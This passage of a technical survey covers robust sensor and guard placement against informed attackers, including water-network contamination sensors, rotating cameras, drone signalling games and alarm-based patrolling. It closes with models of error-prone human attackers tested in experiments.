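Krause and colleagues tested SATURATE on the large network from the Battle of the Water Sensor Networks. They replaced the contest's random contaminations with an attacker who knows the sensor locations and chooses among 3,424 contaminations, each of which reaches at least 10% of the network. They compared SATURATE with greedy selection and with simulated annealing, a search that swaps sensors at random and sometimes accepts a worse placement to avoid getting stuck.

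When the aim was to shorten the worst-case detection time, greedy selection made no progress. Each simulation lasted 48 hours, and an undetected contamination counted as 48 hours. A single missed scenario therefore kept the worst case at 48 hours, and no individual sensor could change that. Most swaps likewise left the score unchanged, so simulated annealing also did poorly. SATURATE did better than both.

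The results differed when the aim was to limit the number of people affected. Some contaminations harm many more people than others, so a sensor that catches the most harmful one improves the worst case immediately, and the next sensor can catch the next most harmful. Greedy selection did reasonably well here, and simulated annealing sometimes beat SATURATE. A planner can tell which situation she is in by checking whether the first few sensors improve her worst-case score.

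Krause and colleagues also found that placements chosen for the worst case did reasonably well on average, but that placements chosen for the average case did not always do well in the worst case. Watson, Hart and Murray (2006), in *Formulation and Optimization of Robust Sensor Placement Problems for Contaminant Warning Systems*, measured how both kinds of placement performed on average and in the worst case. They placed 20 sensors in a real network of about 3,000 junctions and simulated 1,621 contaminations, one at each junction where people draw water. The table gives the number of people sickened.

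| | Best placement for the average | Best placement for the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| **Average contamination** | 685 | 882 |
| **Exceeded by a quarter of contaminations** | 1,011 | 1,445 |
| **Worst contamination** | 4,902 | 3,490 |

Placing sensors to minimize average harm makes the worst case 40% worse than it has to be, and 14 of the 1,621 contaminations then sicken more than 3,500 people. Placing them for the worst case prevents any contamination from sickening that many, but makes the average 29% worse. With the average-case placement, a random attacker would cause one of those 14 contaminations less than 1% of the time, while an informed attacker would always cause the worst one.

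The second placement saves 1,412 more people than the first if the contamination is deliberate and 197 fewer if it is random. It is better on average if informed attackers cause more than about 12% of contaminations. A utility that thinks sabotage is much rarer than that has a good reason to plan for the average, provided it can accept more harm in the worst case.

Watson and colleagues also consider two measures from finance that are less extreme than the worst case. Value at risk is the level of harm that only a small share of scenarios, usually 5%, exceed. The tail-conditional expectation is the average harm within that worst share. Value at risk is a poor guide to deliberate attacks because it leaves out the scenarios an informed attacker would choose, such as the worst 81 of 1,621 equally likely contaminations. In their three networks, placements that did well on one of the three measures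 tended to do well on the others. They suggest that planners may be able to use the worst case alone, since it is the easiest to optimise.

The worst case is at least ten times harder to optimise than the average. Watson and colleagues found that standard integer-programming software could run for days on the robust problems without finishing. Heuristic searches found good placements within hours, but could not always prove they were the best.

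The planner can also aim for both a good average and a good worst case. *Robust Sensor Placement for Detecting Adversarial Contaminations in Water Distribution Systems* (2009) applies SATURATE to this problem in a hypothetical network with more than 12,000 nodes, and allows for sensor failures. SATURATE can handle both extensions because an average of submodular scores is also submodular. The planner can treat the average over all events as one more scenario with its own target, and replace each scenario's score with its expected value over possible sensor failures.

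### Uncertain odds and exact solutions

A planner may know something about the attack odds without knowing them exactly, a case between a random attacker with known odds and an informed attacker. In *Robust optimization of contaminant sensor placement for community water systems*, Carr, Greenberg and colleagues (2006) write sensor placement as an integer program (an optimisation problem with whole-number decisions) with uncertain numbers in its objective. They then look for the placement with the best worst case over the values those numbers could take.

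How hard this is depends on how the numbers can vary. Under one set of assumptions, a single placement is best whatever the true values are, so the uncertainty doesn't matter. Under others, the planner can find the worst values for any given placement by sorting. Suppose a placement leaves three possible events with damage of 9, 6 and 3, and each event has a probability between 0.1 and 0.6. The worst odds give the most damaging event as much probability as the limits allow, then the next:

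$$0.6\times9+0.3\times6+0.1\times3=7.5.$$

Equal odds would give an expected loss of 6, and an informed attacker would cause a loss of 9. The planner should therefore set wider limits the less she trusts her estimates.

In another model by Carr and colleagues, duality turns the search for the worst values into a minimisation, which the planner can merge with her own problem into one integer program. Their hardest model multiplies uncertain quantities together. They prove that it is NP-hard even in simplified form, and offer an approximation that is guaranteed to be near-optimal.

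*Mixed-Integer Programming for a Class of Robust Submodular Maximization Problems* (Huang, Wu and Küçükyavuz, 2023) gives an exact method for the problem that SATURATE approximates. The method starts with an optimistic estimate of the worst-case score. A solver finds the placement with the best estimated score, and the method calculates that placement's true score in every scenario. If the true worst case is below the estimate, the method adds a constraint based on the worst scenario to correct the estimate, then solves again. If the two agree, no other placement can do better.

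The constraints come from diminishing returns. A placement $A$ cannot score more in a scenario than some other placement $S$ does, plus the separate gains from adding each sensor in $A$ to $S$. In the four-location example, write $x_1,x_2,y_1,y_2$ for 1 or 0 according to whether $s_1,s_2,t_1,t_2$ has a sensor, and $\eta$ for the estimate. Starting from an empty network and the first scenario, the constraint is

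$$\eta\le x_1+0.01\,(y_1+y_2).$$

The solver chooses $s_1$ and $t_1$, with an estimated score of 1.01. Their true worst-case score is 0.01, in the second scenario. This adds the constraint

$$\eta\le 0.01+0.99\,x_2+0.01\,y_2.$$

The solver now chooses $s_1$ and $s_2$, with an estimated score of 1. Their true score is also 1, so the search ends. Huang and colleagues prove that one constraint for each placement examined is enough, however many scenarios there are. The number of placements to examine can still grow exponentially.

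They also solve a version that divides each scenario's score by the best score any placement could achieve there. Suppose a placement protects 2 people in one scenario, where 2 is the maximum, and 10 in another, where 20 is possible. The ratio is 100% in the first and 50% in the second, so the second counts as worse even though more people are protected. This version suits a planner who wants to stay close to the best achievable result in every scenario. It doesn't predict what an attacker will choose if he wants to do as much harm as possible.

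### Attackers who disable sensors

An attacker who knows where the sensors are may also be able to disable some of them. In the earlier example, with three targets worth 10, 6 and 2, three perfect sensors can watch every target. If the attacker can disable one sensor before he strikes, he disables the one at the first target and gains 10. The defender can limit his gain to 6 by putting two sensors at the first target and one at the second. A fourth sensor, at the second target, would limit it to 2. The spare sensor at the first target adds no protection against random events, and with only three sensors, placing it there leaves the third target unwatched.

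Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2015), in *Resilient Observation Selection in Adversarial Settings*, study this problem for sensors that help predict a quantity, such as the average traffic flow in a region. The attacker sees all $N$ sensors and disables $K$ of them. The planner wants the remaining sensors to leave as little uncertainty as possible, so she solves

$$\min_{|S|=N}\;\max_{D\subseteq S,\;|D|=K}\;\sigma^2(S\setminus D),$$

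where $D$ is the set of disabled sensors and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prediction error.

SATURATE could in principle handle this by treating each possible attack as a scenario, but with 37 possible sites and five disabled sensors there would be 435,897 scenarios. Laszka and colleagues instead adapt greedy selection. The ordinary greedy method has no basis for choosing the first $K$ sensors, because the attacker would disable all of them. If there are exactly $K+1$ sensors, he leaves only the least informative one working, so the best first step is to choose the $K+1$ sensors that are individually most informative. The planner then adds one sensor at a time, each time choosing the one that gives the best result after the worst attack.

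If returns diminish from that point on, the method achieves at least

$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac1N\Bigr)^{N-K}$$

of the best possible reduction in variance. With seven sensors, this is 60% if the attacker disables one of them and 14% if he disables six.

The results were much better than that in a test on traffic data from 37 road stations in the San Francisco Bay Area. With seven sensors, the greedy selection was close to the best possible and often identical to it. The table compares the best selection that ignores attacks with the best one that allows for them.

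| Sensors disabled | Extra variance after an attack if the planner ignored attacks | Extra variance without an attack if she allowed for them |
|---|---|---|
| **1 or 2** | 17% to 49% | Under 10% |
| **5** | 711% | Under 50% |
| **6** | 502% | Under 50% |

Planning for an attack on one or two sensors therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when there is no attack. Planning for the loss of five or six reduces it more, but prevents a much larger loss of accuracy after an attack. An ordinary selection probably loses so much accuracy because it avoids stations that duplicate each other, so the few that survive may provide little information about the region as a whole.

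Finding the most damaging attack is NP-hard. An attacker who picks sensors one at a time can in theory cause far less damage than the best attack would, but in the traffic data this approach came within 4% of the best attack.

### What randomising between placements adds

If the defender can move her sensors, or can switch them on and off without the attacker noticing, she can choose between placements at random. In the four-location example with one sensor, the best fixed choice is $t_1$ or $t_2$, with a worst-case score of 0.01. Placing the sensor at $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability gives an expected score of 0.5 in each scenario. With two sensors, she gains nothing by randomising, because fixed sensors at $s_1$ and $s_2$ already achieve the maximum. Randomising is therefore most useful when she has too few sensors to deal with every scenario.

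It also makes planning easier. The reweighting method that Krause, Roper and Golovin published in 2011 only has to find a good placement for given odds of each scenario. In the example, it starts with equal odds, so $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equally good and far better than $t_1$ and $t_2$. After choosing $s_1$, it raises the odds of the second scenario and then chooses $s_2$.

At each step the planner maximises an average, so she keeps the 63% guarantee without the extra sensors that SATURATE may use. A utility deciding whether to buy portable sensors should consider this advantage as well as the higher detection rate.

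### Fixed cameras that turn

A fixed camera may still be able to rotate. An intruder can learn where it is without knowing which way it will point, so the defender can randomise its direction. Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection*, choose the positions and directions together.

Each placement's score is the value of an inner zero-sum game in which the defender chooses the probability of each combination of directions and the intruder chooses the probability of each path. The outer problem is to find the placement with the highest score.

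The payoff in the inner game is the negative logarithm of the probability that every camera misses the intruder. If camera $q$ has detection probability $p_q$ and covers $V^q_{ij}$ of the places on path $j$ when the cameras use directions $i$, the payoff is

$$-\ln p_{\text{miss}}(i,j)=-\sum_q V^q_{ij}\,\ln(1-p_q).$$

Suppose two corridors lead to a vault, and each camera catches 75% of the intruders who pass through its view. Watching a corridor full-time is worth $-\ln 0.25=1.39$. A single camera that sees only one corridor scores zero, because the intruder takes the other. A camera placed where the corridors meet can turn towards either, and scores 0.69 by dividing its time equally, so a greedy planner would start with it. If she then adds a camera that watches the first corridor, she can point the turning camera permanently at the second, which raises the score to 1.39.

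### Solving the inner game by updating weights

Ten cameras with four possible directions each have 1,048,576 combinations of directions, too many for an ordinary linear program. But the payoff is a sum over cameras, so for given odds of the attacker taking each path, each camera's best direction does not depend on the other cameras' directions. The defender can therefore choose each camera's direction separately, comparing only 40 options in all.

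The algorithm of Bhargav and colleagues runs in rounds. Each path has a weight that sets the odds of the intruder using it, and all the weights start equal. In each round, every camera turns in the direction that works best against the current odds. The algorithm then calculates how well the cameras watch each path and lowers the weights of the well-watched ones, which makes the intruder more likely to use the others. After many rounds, the average of the cameras' choices and the average of the intruder's odds approach a Nash equilibrium.

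The update multiplies a path's weight by $\beta$, a number below 1, raised to the power of the defender's payoff on that path. Bhargav and colleagues print a minus sign in the exponent, but implementations should omit the minus sign because it would send the intruder towards the best-watched paths.

After $T$ rounds with $n$ possible paths, and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most about

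$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{T}}+\frac{\ln n}{T}.$$

The number of cameras does not appear in this bound. With 50 paths, it takes about 7.8 million rounds to guarantee an error below 0.001. In the experiments, the payoffs settled close to their final values within a few hundred rounds.

The logarithm makes the game easier to solve but changes what the defender is optimising. Suppose one schedule points a camera with a detection probability of 0.8 at a path half the time, and another points a camera with a detection probability of 0.5 at it all the time. The first has the higher expected payoff, 0.80 compared with 0.69, but it misses 60% of intruders on that path, compared with 50% for the second. The payoff is also the same whether two cameras watch a path on the same nights or on different ones, although using different nights misses fewer intruders. A planner should therefore calculate the actual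 chance of a miss on every path before adopting a schedule.

Checking whether the defender's list is missing any good routes does become easier. Expected payoffs add up from place to place along a path, so the shortest-path method can find the intruder's best route by this measure among all possible routes, including those not on her list.

### How well greedy placement works

Bhargav and colleagues choose the positions greedily, solving the inner game for each camera and location they consider adding. The score is not submodular. In the vault example, a camera that watches only the first corridor adds nothing by itself but 0.69 once the turning camera is in place. They therefore prove a weaker guarantee for a budget of $B$ cameras:

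$$v(\text{greedy})\;\ge\;\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{best})-(B-1)\,\epsilon\bigr].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most a camera's contribution can grow because other cameras are already in place. Bhargav and colleagues show that $\epsilon$ is at most twice the sum of the $B$ largest contributions that single cameras could make on any path. The best placement can't score more than that sum, so with two or more cameras, substituting this bound into the formula guarantees only that the greedy score is above a negative number, which is true of any placement.

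The true $\epsilon$ is usually smaller, and Bhargav and colleagues found much tighter limits when they estimated it from their test cases. But even the exact value sometimes guarantees nothing, such as when each of two cameras can see only its own corridor.

The experiments are more encouraging. Bhargav and colleagues used a grid of 361 cells divided into nine rooms, with 14 possible camera positions and an intruder who chooses among 50 varied paths. Each camera could point in any one of four directions and see three cells. For budgets of one to five cameras, they compared greedy placement with an exhaustive search on more than 50 cases. Greedy placement achieved the best possible score in over half the cases and averaged 92% of it overall.

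Cameras that turn probably help because each one can watch several paths, so it has some value even before the others are installed. In a separate comparison, choosing both the positions and the schedule scored higher than placing cameras at random or pointing them in each direction equally often.

The 92% refers to the logarithmic score, so the number of missed intruders can differ by more than 8%. For example, if both schedules were fixed and the best placement scored 3 on the intruder's best path, that placement would miss 5.0% of intruders there. A placement with 92% of that score would miss 6.3%, about a quarter more.

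## Sensors that detect an attack but cannot stop it

The plans so far treat a detected attack as a stopped attack. But a drone over a wildlife park can only report a poacher, and a ranger still has to reach him in time. If $d_i$ is the probability that a sensor at target $i$ notices an attack, the expected loss there becomes

$$L_i=v_i\bigl(1-d_i\,\Pr[\text{sensor at } i \text{ and responder within reach}]\bigr).$$

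The defender therefore has to choose the positions of sensors and guards together. Suppose she has one perfect sensor and one guard for two equal rooms. The guard responds only to the sensor's reports, and he can reach a room in time only from the post beside it. If she places the sensor and the guard by separate coin tosses, she stops 25% of attacks. She stops 50% if she uses a single toss to send both to the same room.

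A visible sensor can also help when no responder is near, if the attacker takes it as a warning and leaves.

### Patrollers and drones

*Strategic Coordination of Human Patrollers and Mobile Sensors with Signaling* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) combines both effects in a "sensor-empowered security game". The defender assigns patrollers and mobile sensors to targets on a map. A patroller catches any attacker at the target it guards, and a sensor's report brings any patroller within a set distance. Each target therefore has a patroller, a sensor with a patroller in reach, a sensor with no patroller in reach, or nothing. The attacker knows the probability of each case and picks a target to visit. If he sees a sensor there, he can still leave, and both players then get a payoff of zero.

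In one example, eight equally important areas form a ring around a park, and the defender has one patroller and four drones. The defender gets 1 if she catches the poacher and −5 if he succeeds. The poacher gets −1 if he is caught and 1.25 if he succeeds. The patroller can respond to a drone in either neighbouring area. Each night the defender picks the patroller's area at random and places two drones on each side of it, so two are next to the patroller and two are one step further away.

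A poacher who sees a drone knows there is a 50% chance that a patroller is nearby. His expected payoff from attacking is 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.125, so he attacks. To deter him, the drones can send an alert whenever the patroller is near and 80% of the time when the patroller is not. The patroller is then near in five out of nine alerts, which reduces the expected payoff from attacking after an alert to zero. The usual tie-breaking rule assumes that an indifferent poacher leaves.

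| Plan | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| **Patroller alone** | −4.25 |
| **Four drones, none next to the patroller** | −4.25 |
| **Two drones next to the patroller, two further away, no alerts** | −2.75 |
| **The same positions, with alerts** | −2.00 |
| **Visible drones that could stop a poacher themselves** | −1.75 |

If the drones could stop poachers, the defender could put them in any four areas without a patroller. Drones that only report are worthless if they are all out of the patroller's reach, because the poacher knows that nobody will come. The two drones next to the patroller also make the other two useful, because they make an alert believable.

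Xu and colleagues state that −2.75 is the most the defender can get without signalling, but this holds only if she must fly all four drones every night. If she leaves one of the two outer drones on the ground two nights in five, the patroller is near five drones in nine. Seeing a drone is then enough to make the poacher leave, and the defender gets −2.00 without any alerts. A drone that stays quiet when no patroller is near has no effect, so she loses nothing by grounding it.

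### How often a sensor can bluff

Let $y$ be the probability that a target has a sensor with a responder near, and $z$ the probability that it has a sensor without one. The attacker gains $G$ if he succeeds and loses $C$ if someone catches him. If the sensor always warns when a responder is near and warns a fraction $f$ of the time when none is, the attacker prefers to leave as long as

$$f\,z\,G\le y\,C,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad f\le\frac{y\,C}{z\,G}.$$

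Suppose a sensor always watches one target, and a guard is near enough to catch an attacker 30% of the time. If an attack succeeds, the attacker gains 10 and the defender loses 10. If the guard catches the attacker, the attacker loses 5 and the defender loses nothing. When the guard is away, the sensor can falsely signal that the guard is near up to 0.3 × 5 / (0.7 × 10), or about 21%, of the time and still deter the attacker.

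| Warnings when no guard is near | Guard near, given a warning | Attacker's payoff if he ignores a warning | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 100% | −5 | 7.0 |
| **21% of the time** | 67% | 0 | 5.5 |
| **50% of the time** | 46% | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| **Always** | 30% | 5.5 | 7.0 |

Warnings that are always honest do not help the defender, because they only drive away attackers whom the guard would have caught. Her entire gain of 1.5 comes from bluffing. If she bluffs too often, the attacker ignores every warning and she loses as much as she would without warnings.

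The defender gains nothing from bluffing if the game is zero-sum. Suppose catching the attacker is worth 5 to her, the same amount that he loses. Her expected loss without warnings is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, and it is the same with the best warnings. Warnings prevent some successful attacks, but she also gives up the chance to catch the attacker.

The defender has to fix the warning rule in advance, for example in the drone's software. If she decided case by case, she would warn whenever she thought a warning would work, and attackers would stop believing her. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) propose a similar commitment for states, which could use laws or automated algorithms to fix in advance how they will signal their resolve.

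Xu and colleagues expect attackers to learn the rule by ignoring some warnings and sharing what happens. Learning is hardest when the rule leaves attackers close to indifferent between heeding a warning and ignoring it. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) bounds how much a sender can lose when the receiver has to learn a signalling rule from experience. The bound grows as the receiver gets closer to changing his mind. With the 21% rule, an attacker who judges by the last 20 warnings will conclude about half the time that warnings are worth ignoring, which cuts the defender's gain from 1.5 to about 0.7. Bluffing less makes the warnings easier to trust but also deters fewer attacks, so it hardly helps in this example.

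### Placing patrollers first

Xu and colleagues prove that finding the best joint plan is NP-hard even in zero-sum games. Suppose every target without a patroller has a sensor, and patrollers can respond only to neighbouring targets. The defender can then protect everything only if every target has a patroller on it or next to it. Deciding whether a given number of patrollers can do this is the dominating set problem, which is NP-hard.

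Placing the patrollers is the hard part. Xu and colleagues use column generation, in which each new placement has to score well against the current plan. Every target has one score for a patroller, another for a sensor with a patroller in reach, and a third for a sensor with no patroller in reach. Once the patrollers are placed, their positions determine which sensor score applies at each remaining target, and the sensors go to the targets with the highest scores. In zero-sum games, a modified greedy method for placing the patrollers guarantees at least 32% of the best total score at each step.

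The algorithm ran at least six times as fast with this method as with an exact search for placements, but its plans were somewhat worse. The two versions solved zero-sum games with roughly 80 to 100 targets in ten minutes.

Patrollers tend to go where they can respond to many sensors. In a sample plan for 15 targets, three patrollers and seven drones, *Evolutionary Approach to Security Games with Signaling* (2022) assigns patrollers most often to three central targets, each connected to five others. The resulting coverage is not proportional to the targets' values.

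Xu and colleagues also compared ways of spending a fixed budget in random games with 30 targets. The budget could buy seven patrollers, and the defender could trade some of them for sensors at a rate of three, five or seven sensors per patroller. At all three rates, a mix of patrollers and sensors did better than patrollers alone, but many sensors with very few patrollers did badly.

In a second test on ring-shaped maps, four patrollers with ten sensors did better than six patrollers without sensors. The two teams would cost the same if a patroller cost as much as five sensors. Signalling improved the result further, but the improvement shrank as the games approached zero-sum. The comparison may overstate the benefit of signalling if the defender without signals had to use all her sensors every time.

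### Missed attackers and unseen warnings

A drone that searches for poachers at night with a thermal camera can miss someone under a tree, and a poacher may not see the drone's lights. Bondi, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *To Signal or Not To Signal*, add both errors to the game. They also let patrollers move to a neighbouring target when nobody has detected anything, in case a sensor has missed an attacker.

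A defender whose sensors miss attackers should sometimes warn even when they have detected nothing. Suppose a guard is near 80% of the time, and the payoffs are the same as in the bluffing example. A perfect sensor could warn every time, and the attacker would always leave. But suppose the sensor misses 30% of attackers and the guard comes only if it detects one. If it warns only after a detection, an attacker who sees no warning knows he is safe, and the defender's expected loss is 3. If it also warns 47% of the time when it has detected nothing, the attacker can't tell whether he has been detected and still prefers to leave after a warning, so her loss falls to 1.6.

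Bondi and colleagues simulated games with ten targets, one patroller and three drones. As the miss rate rose from 0 to 90%, the defender's expected payoff fell by 12% if she planned for misses and by 210% if she ignored them. The attacker chose a target with a drone 68% of the time when she ignored misses, compared with 19% when she planned for them, because the targets where she trusted a drone too much were weak points in her defence.

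Warnings that the attacker failed to see did less harm in the simulations. They lowered the defender's payoff by 18% when she ignored this possibility and by 1% when she planned for it. In theory, however, the loss from ignoring it can be arbitrarily large.

Bondi and colleagues found that adding drones was better than adding a patroller when the drones missed 30% of attackers, but worse when they missed 80%. In their simulation of a South African park with three drones, one patroller and a 30% miss rate, a defender who planned as if the drones never missed did worse than one with no drones.

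*Reinforcement Learning for Unified Allocation and Patrolling in Signaling Games with Uncertainty* (2020) adds patrol routes to this kind of game. Its algorithm learned by trial and error to use strategic signals and to keep drones and patrollers in groups.

### Alarms that do not say where

A fixed alarm may reveal that an attack has begun without showing exactly where. Basilico and Gatti (2014), in *Strategic Guard Placement for Optimal Response to Alarms in Security Games*, split the defender's problem into how a guard should respond from a given position and where he should wait. Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2015), in *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals*, develop this into a full patrolling game. Each target has a deadline by which the guard must arrive to stop an attack, and each alarm signal narrows the attack to a group of targets. The attacker can see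 where the guard is and chooses when to strike.

Suppose three equally valuable rooms open onto a hall and share one alarm. The guard needs one minute to walk between the hall and a room, and an attack takes three minutes. From the hall, the guard can reach one room after one minute and a second after three, but the third only after five. If he picks the two rooms at random, he stops two attacks in three. If he is in one of the rooms when the alarm sounds, he can check only one of the other two in time, so an attacker in either of those has an even chance of success.

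The guard should therefore wait in the hall. If he patrolled the rooms, the attacker would strike while he was in one of them. Basilico and colleagues prove that, in general, a single guard should stand at the best position, wait for a signal and then respond, provided that every attack raises an alarm and there are no false alarms.

A second alarm that covers only one room would let the guard in the hall stop every attack. If that alarm sounds, he goes straight to its room, and otherwise he has time to check the other two. If attacks took five minutes, he could check all three rooms in time and would not need the second alarm. More precise alarms are therefore most useful where a responder cannot check every location in time. Basilico and colleagues leave the general problem of placing alarms open, because the planner must know how well guards can respond before she can compare alarm positions.

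Waiting can still be best if the alarm misses some attacks. With a miss rate of $\alpha$, the guard in the hall stops a fraction $(1-\alpha)\times\tfrac23$ of attacks. Any patrol that enters a room stops at most half, since the attacker can strike while the guard is in that room. So waiting is at least as good as patrolling if the miss rate is 25% or less. In one of Basilico and colleagues' examples, the limit is 50%. They also modelled the Expo 2015 site in Milan with about 170 targets. The best position was near the centre, and waiting there remained optimal even when the alarms missed about 30% of attacks.

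On some maps, a guard can keep walking a loop that reaches every target before its deadline, which stops every attack without needing an alarm. A guard who waits for an alarm may fail to stop the attacks it misses. Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2016), in *A Security Game Combining Patrolling and Alarm–Triggered Responses*, prove that waiting can be arbitrarily worse than patrolling when alarms miss attacks. In their tests on maps with 20 targets, the best method for combining patrols with alarm responses improved on the best fixed position for a waiting guard by up to about 10% on sparsely connected maps and 35% on densely connected ones.

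False alarms are harder to include, because an attacker may benefit when one draws the guard away from his post. Lin and colleagues cap the chance of a false alarm. Bondi and colleagues leave false alarms out of their model because patrollers can often check the video, which partly solves the problem. Basilico and colleagues leave them to future work.

In *Coordinating Multiple Defensive Resources in Patrolling Games with Alarm Systems*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) look for the smallest number of guards that lets at least one guard reach each target before its deadline. This is the set cover problem from the pipe networks, except that the targets a guard can reach in time replace a detector's monitoring set. The problem is hard to solve on general maps but easy on rings and on maps without loops. Having that many guards guarantees only that each target has some protection, because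 a guard who can reach any one of several targets may not have time to check them all.

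## Attackers who make mistakes, and evidence from experiments and deployments

An attacker who knows how often the defender watches each target can still choose badly. He may misjudge the odds, settle for the first target that looks good enough, or care about something the defender left out of the attacker's payoffs. In the models so far, the attacker either ignores the defence or responds to it perfectly, but most people probably fall in between.

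### Between random choice and best response

Quantal response is a model of choice in which people usually pick better options but sometimes make mistakes, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If the attacker expects a payoff of $U_i$ from target $i$, he chooses it with probability

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}.$$

$\lambda$ measures how strongly the attacker responds to differences in payoff. At $\lambda=0$ he picks every target equally often, which makes him a random attacker. As $\lambda$ grows, his choice approaches an exact best response. At $\lambda=0.5$, he is about 1.65 times as likely to pick a target as one worth a point less. The size of $\lambda$ depends on the payoff units, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$.

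In the example with targets worth 10, 6 and 2, the defender's equilibrium mixture gives the attacker expected payoffs of 3.75, 3.75 and 2. At $\lambda=0.5$ he attacks the first two targets 41% of the time each and the third 17% of the time. The defender's expected loss is 3.45, between the 3.17 she would lose to a random attacker and the 3.75 to one who always chooses the best target.

If she knows $\lambda$, she can do slightly better by changing the odds. The third target stays uncovered in every row of this table.

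| Attacker | Best coverage of first two targets | Loss with that plan | Loss with equilibrium mixture | Loss with that plan if he makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$\lambda=0$** | 100%, 0% | 2.67 | 3.17 | 6.00 |
| **$\lambda=0.1$** | 79%, 21% | 3.11 | 3.23 | 4.74 |
| **$\lambda=0.5$** | 66%, 34% | 3.42 | 3.45 | 3.96 |
| **No mistakes** | 62.5%, 37.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

A defender who plans for an attacker with $\lambda=0.5$ gains only 0.03 if she is right and loses 0.21 if the attacker makes no mistakes. She should therefore keep the equilibrium mixture unless she is nearly certain that he makes mistakes.

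Mistakes matter much more when the game is not zero-sum. In the earlier two-target case, the defender covered target 1 49% of the time and expected a payoff of 4.9, because the attacker slightly preferred that target. The attacker's payoffs run from −1 to 1, so $\lambda=5$ makes him about as careful as $\lambda=0.5$ does when payoffs run from −10 to 10. With $\lambda=5$, he attacks target 1 only 55% of the time, and her expected payoff falls to 0.49. If she cuts coverage of target 1 to 37%, he attacks it 93% of the time and her expected payoff rises to 3.19. Against an attacker who never errs, the same change would lower her expected payoff by 1.2.

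### How people judge coverage

Quantal response still assumes that the attacker calculates expected payoffs and then errs around them. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) replace the expected payoff with a simple weighted sum,

$$\hat U_i=w_1c_i+w_2R_i+w_3P_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the coverage probability, $R_i$ the attacker's reward for success and $P_i$ his penalty if caught, written as a negative number. They fitted the weights to the choices of 33 people in ten games and got −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15.

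With these weights, ten more percentage points of coverage cut the odds of an attack on a target by about 63%, whatever the stakes. An attacker who calculated expected payoffs would react more strongly to extra coverage where he had more to win or lose. Yet the weighted sum predicted people's choices better when Nguyen and colleagues tested both models on 100 other games. The choices were consistent with the weighted sum in 51% of the games and with ordinary quantal response in 8%. Adding the defender's payoffs to the sum did not improve its predictions.

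An attacker of this kind strongly prefers uncovered targets. With the fitted weights, he attacks the third target 87% of the time when the defender uses the equilibrium mixture in the three-target example, and her loss falls to about 2.2. These figures are only rough, because the weights come from games with a penalty for getting caught, which this example lacks. The same preference would hurt a defender who had much to lose at a target but left it uncovered because the attacker had little to gain there.

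This happened in an experiment reported in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013). At one target, a successful attack gained the attacker 1 point and lost the defender 9. A plan based on ordinary quantal response covered that target 13% of the time, and 12% of players attacked it. Another plan, which allowed for attackers being especially drawn to the least-covered target, covered the 1-point target 35% of the time. Under that plan nobody attacked it, and most players chose a target where the defender roughly broke even.

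Yang and colleagues also tried prospect theory, a psychological model in which people overrate small probabilities and feel losses more than twice as strongly as gains. Plans based on it did worse than those based on quantal response. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* found that the weighted sum clearly outperformed ordinary quantal response for opportunistic crime as well. Predictions improved further when the model allowed for people misjudging probabilities, though they did not misjudge them in the way prospect theory describes.

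### Experiments with human attackers

Yang and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each player attacked one of eight gates, three of which had a guard. Players saw each gate's reward, penalty and probability of having a guard, but not where the guards were. They earned 50 cents plus a cent per point and learned their results only at the end.

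The main experiment tested ten defensive plans on each of seven payoff tables. On six of the seven tables, the three plans based on quantal response did significantly better than the plan designed for an attacker who never errs. They also beat the maximin plan, which maximizes the defender's worst possible result, on all seven.

The coverage and player choices published for one of the tables show why. COBRA, an earlier method, guards against the choice that would be worst for the defender among targets that are nearly the attacker's best. The averages below are the defender's expected payoffs given the gates that about 90 players chose.

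| Plan | Average payoff | Payoff at her worst gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker never errs** | −0.2 | −6.0 |
| **COBRA** | 0.1 | −6.0 |
| **Quantal response, $\lambda=0.76$** | 1.3 | −3.9 |
| **Maximin** | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The first plan makes all eight gates worth about one point to the attacker. It assumes he will break the tie by choosing the second gate, where the defender's expected payoff is 5.8. Only 11% of players chose it. The others spread across the remaining gates, including two with no coverage.

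Every gate was equally good for those players, so they were not making mistakes. The plan failed because it relied on attackers breaking ties in the defender's favour, which would be just as risky against a perfectly rational attacker. The plan for an attacker who never errs ties all eight gates in at least four of the seven tables, so part of its poor record comes from that reliance on tie-breaking and not from human error.

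The quantal-response plan moved coverage away from gates that attracted attackers but where the defender lost little if an attack succeeded. It reduced coverage of the second gate, where she lost 2 from a successful attack, from 78% to 52%, and raised coverage of the first gate, where she lost 10, from 42% to 54%. The maximin plan shifted coverage much further, to 18% at the second gate and 75% at the first. It was the safest plan, but it assigned guards to gates that hardly anyone wanted to attack.

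Across all the plans, about two-thirds of players chose a gate other than the one with the highest expected payoff. Quantal response predicted fairly well how the choices would be spread over the gates. It could not predict individual choices any better than assuming that every player picks the gate with the highest expected payoff, because it always gives that gate the highest probability.

### Limiting the damage without a model of the attacker

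The right $\lambda$ is hard to know in advance. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues propose a method called MATCH that does not need it. If $t^*$ is the attacker's best target, the defender requires that for every other target $t$,

$$U_D(t^*)-U_D(t)\;\le\;\beta\,\bigl[U_A(t^*)-U_A(t)\bigr].$$

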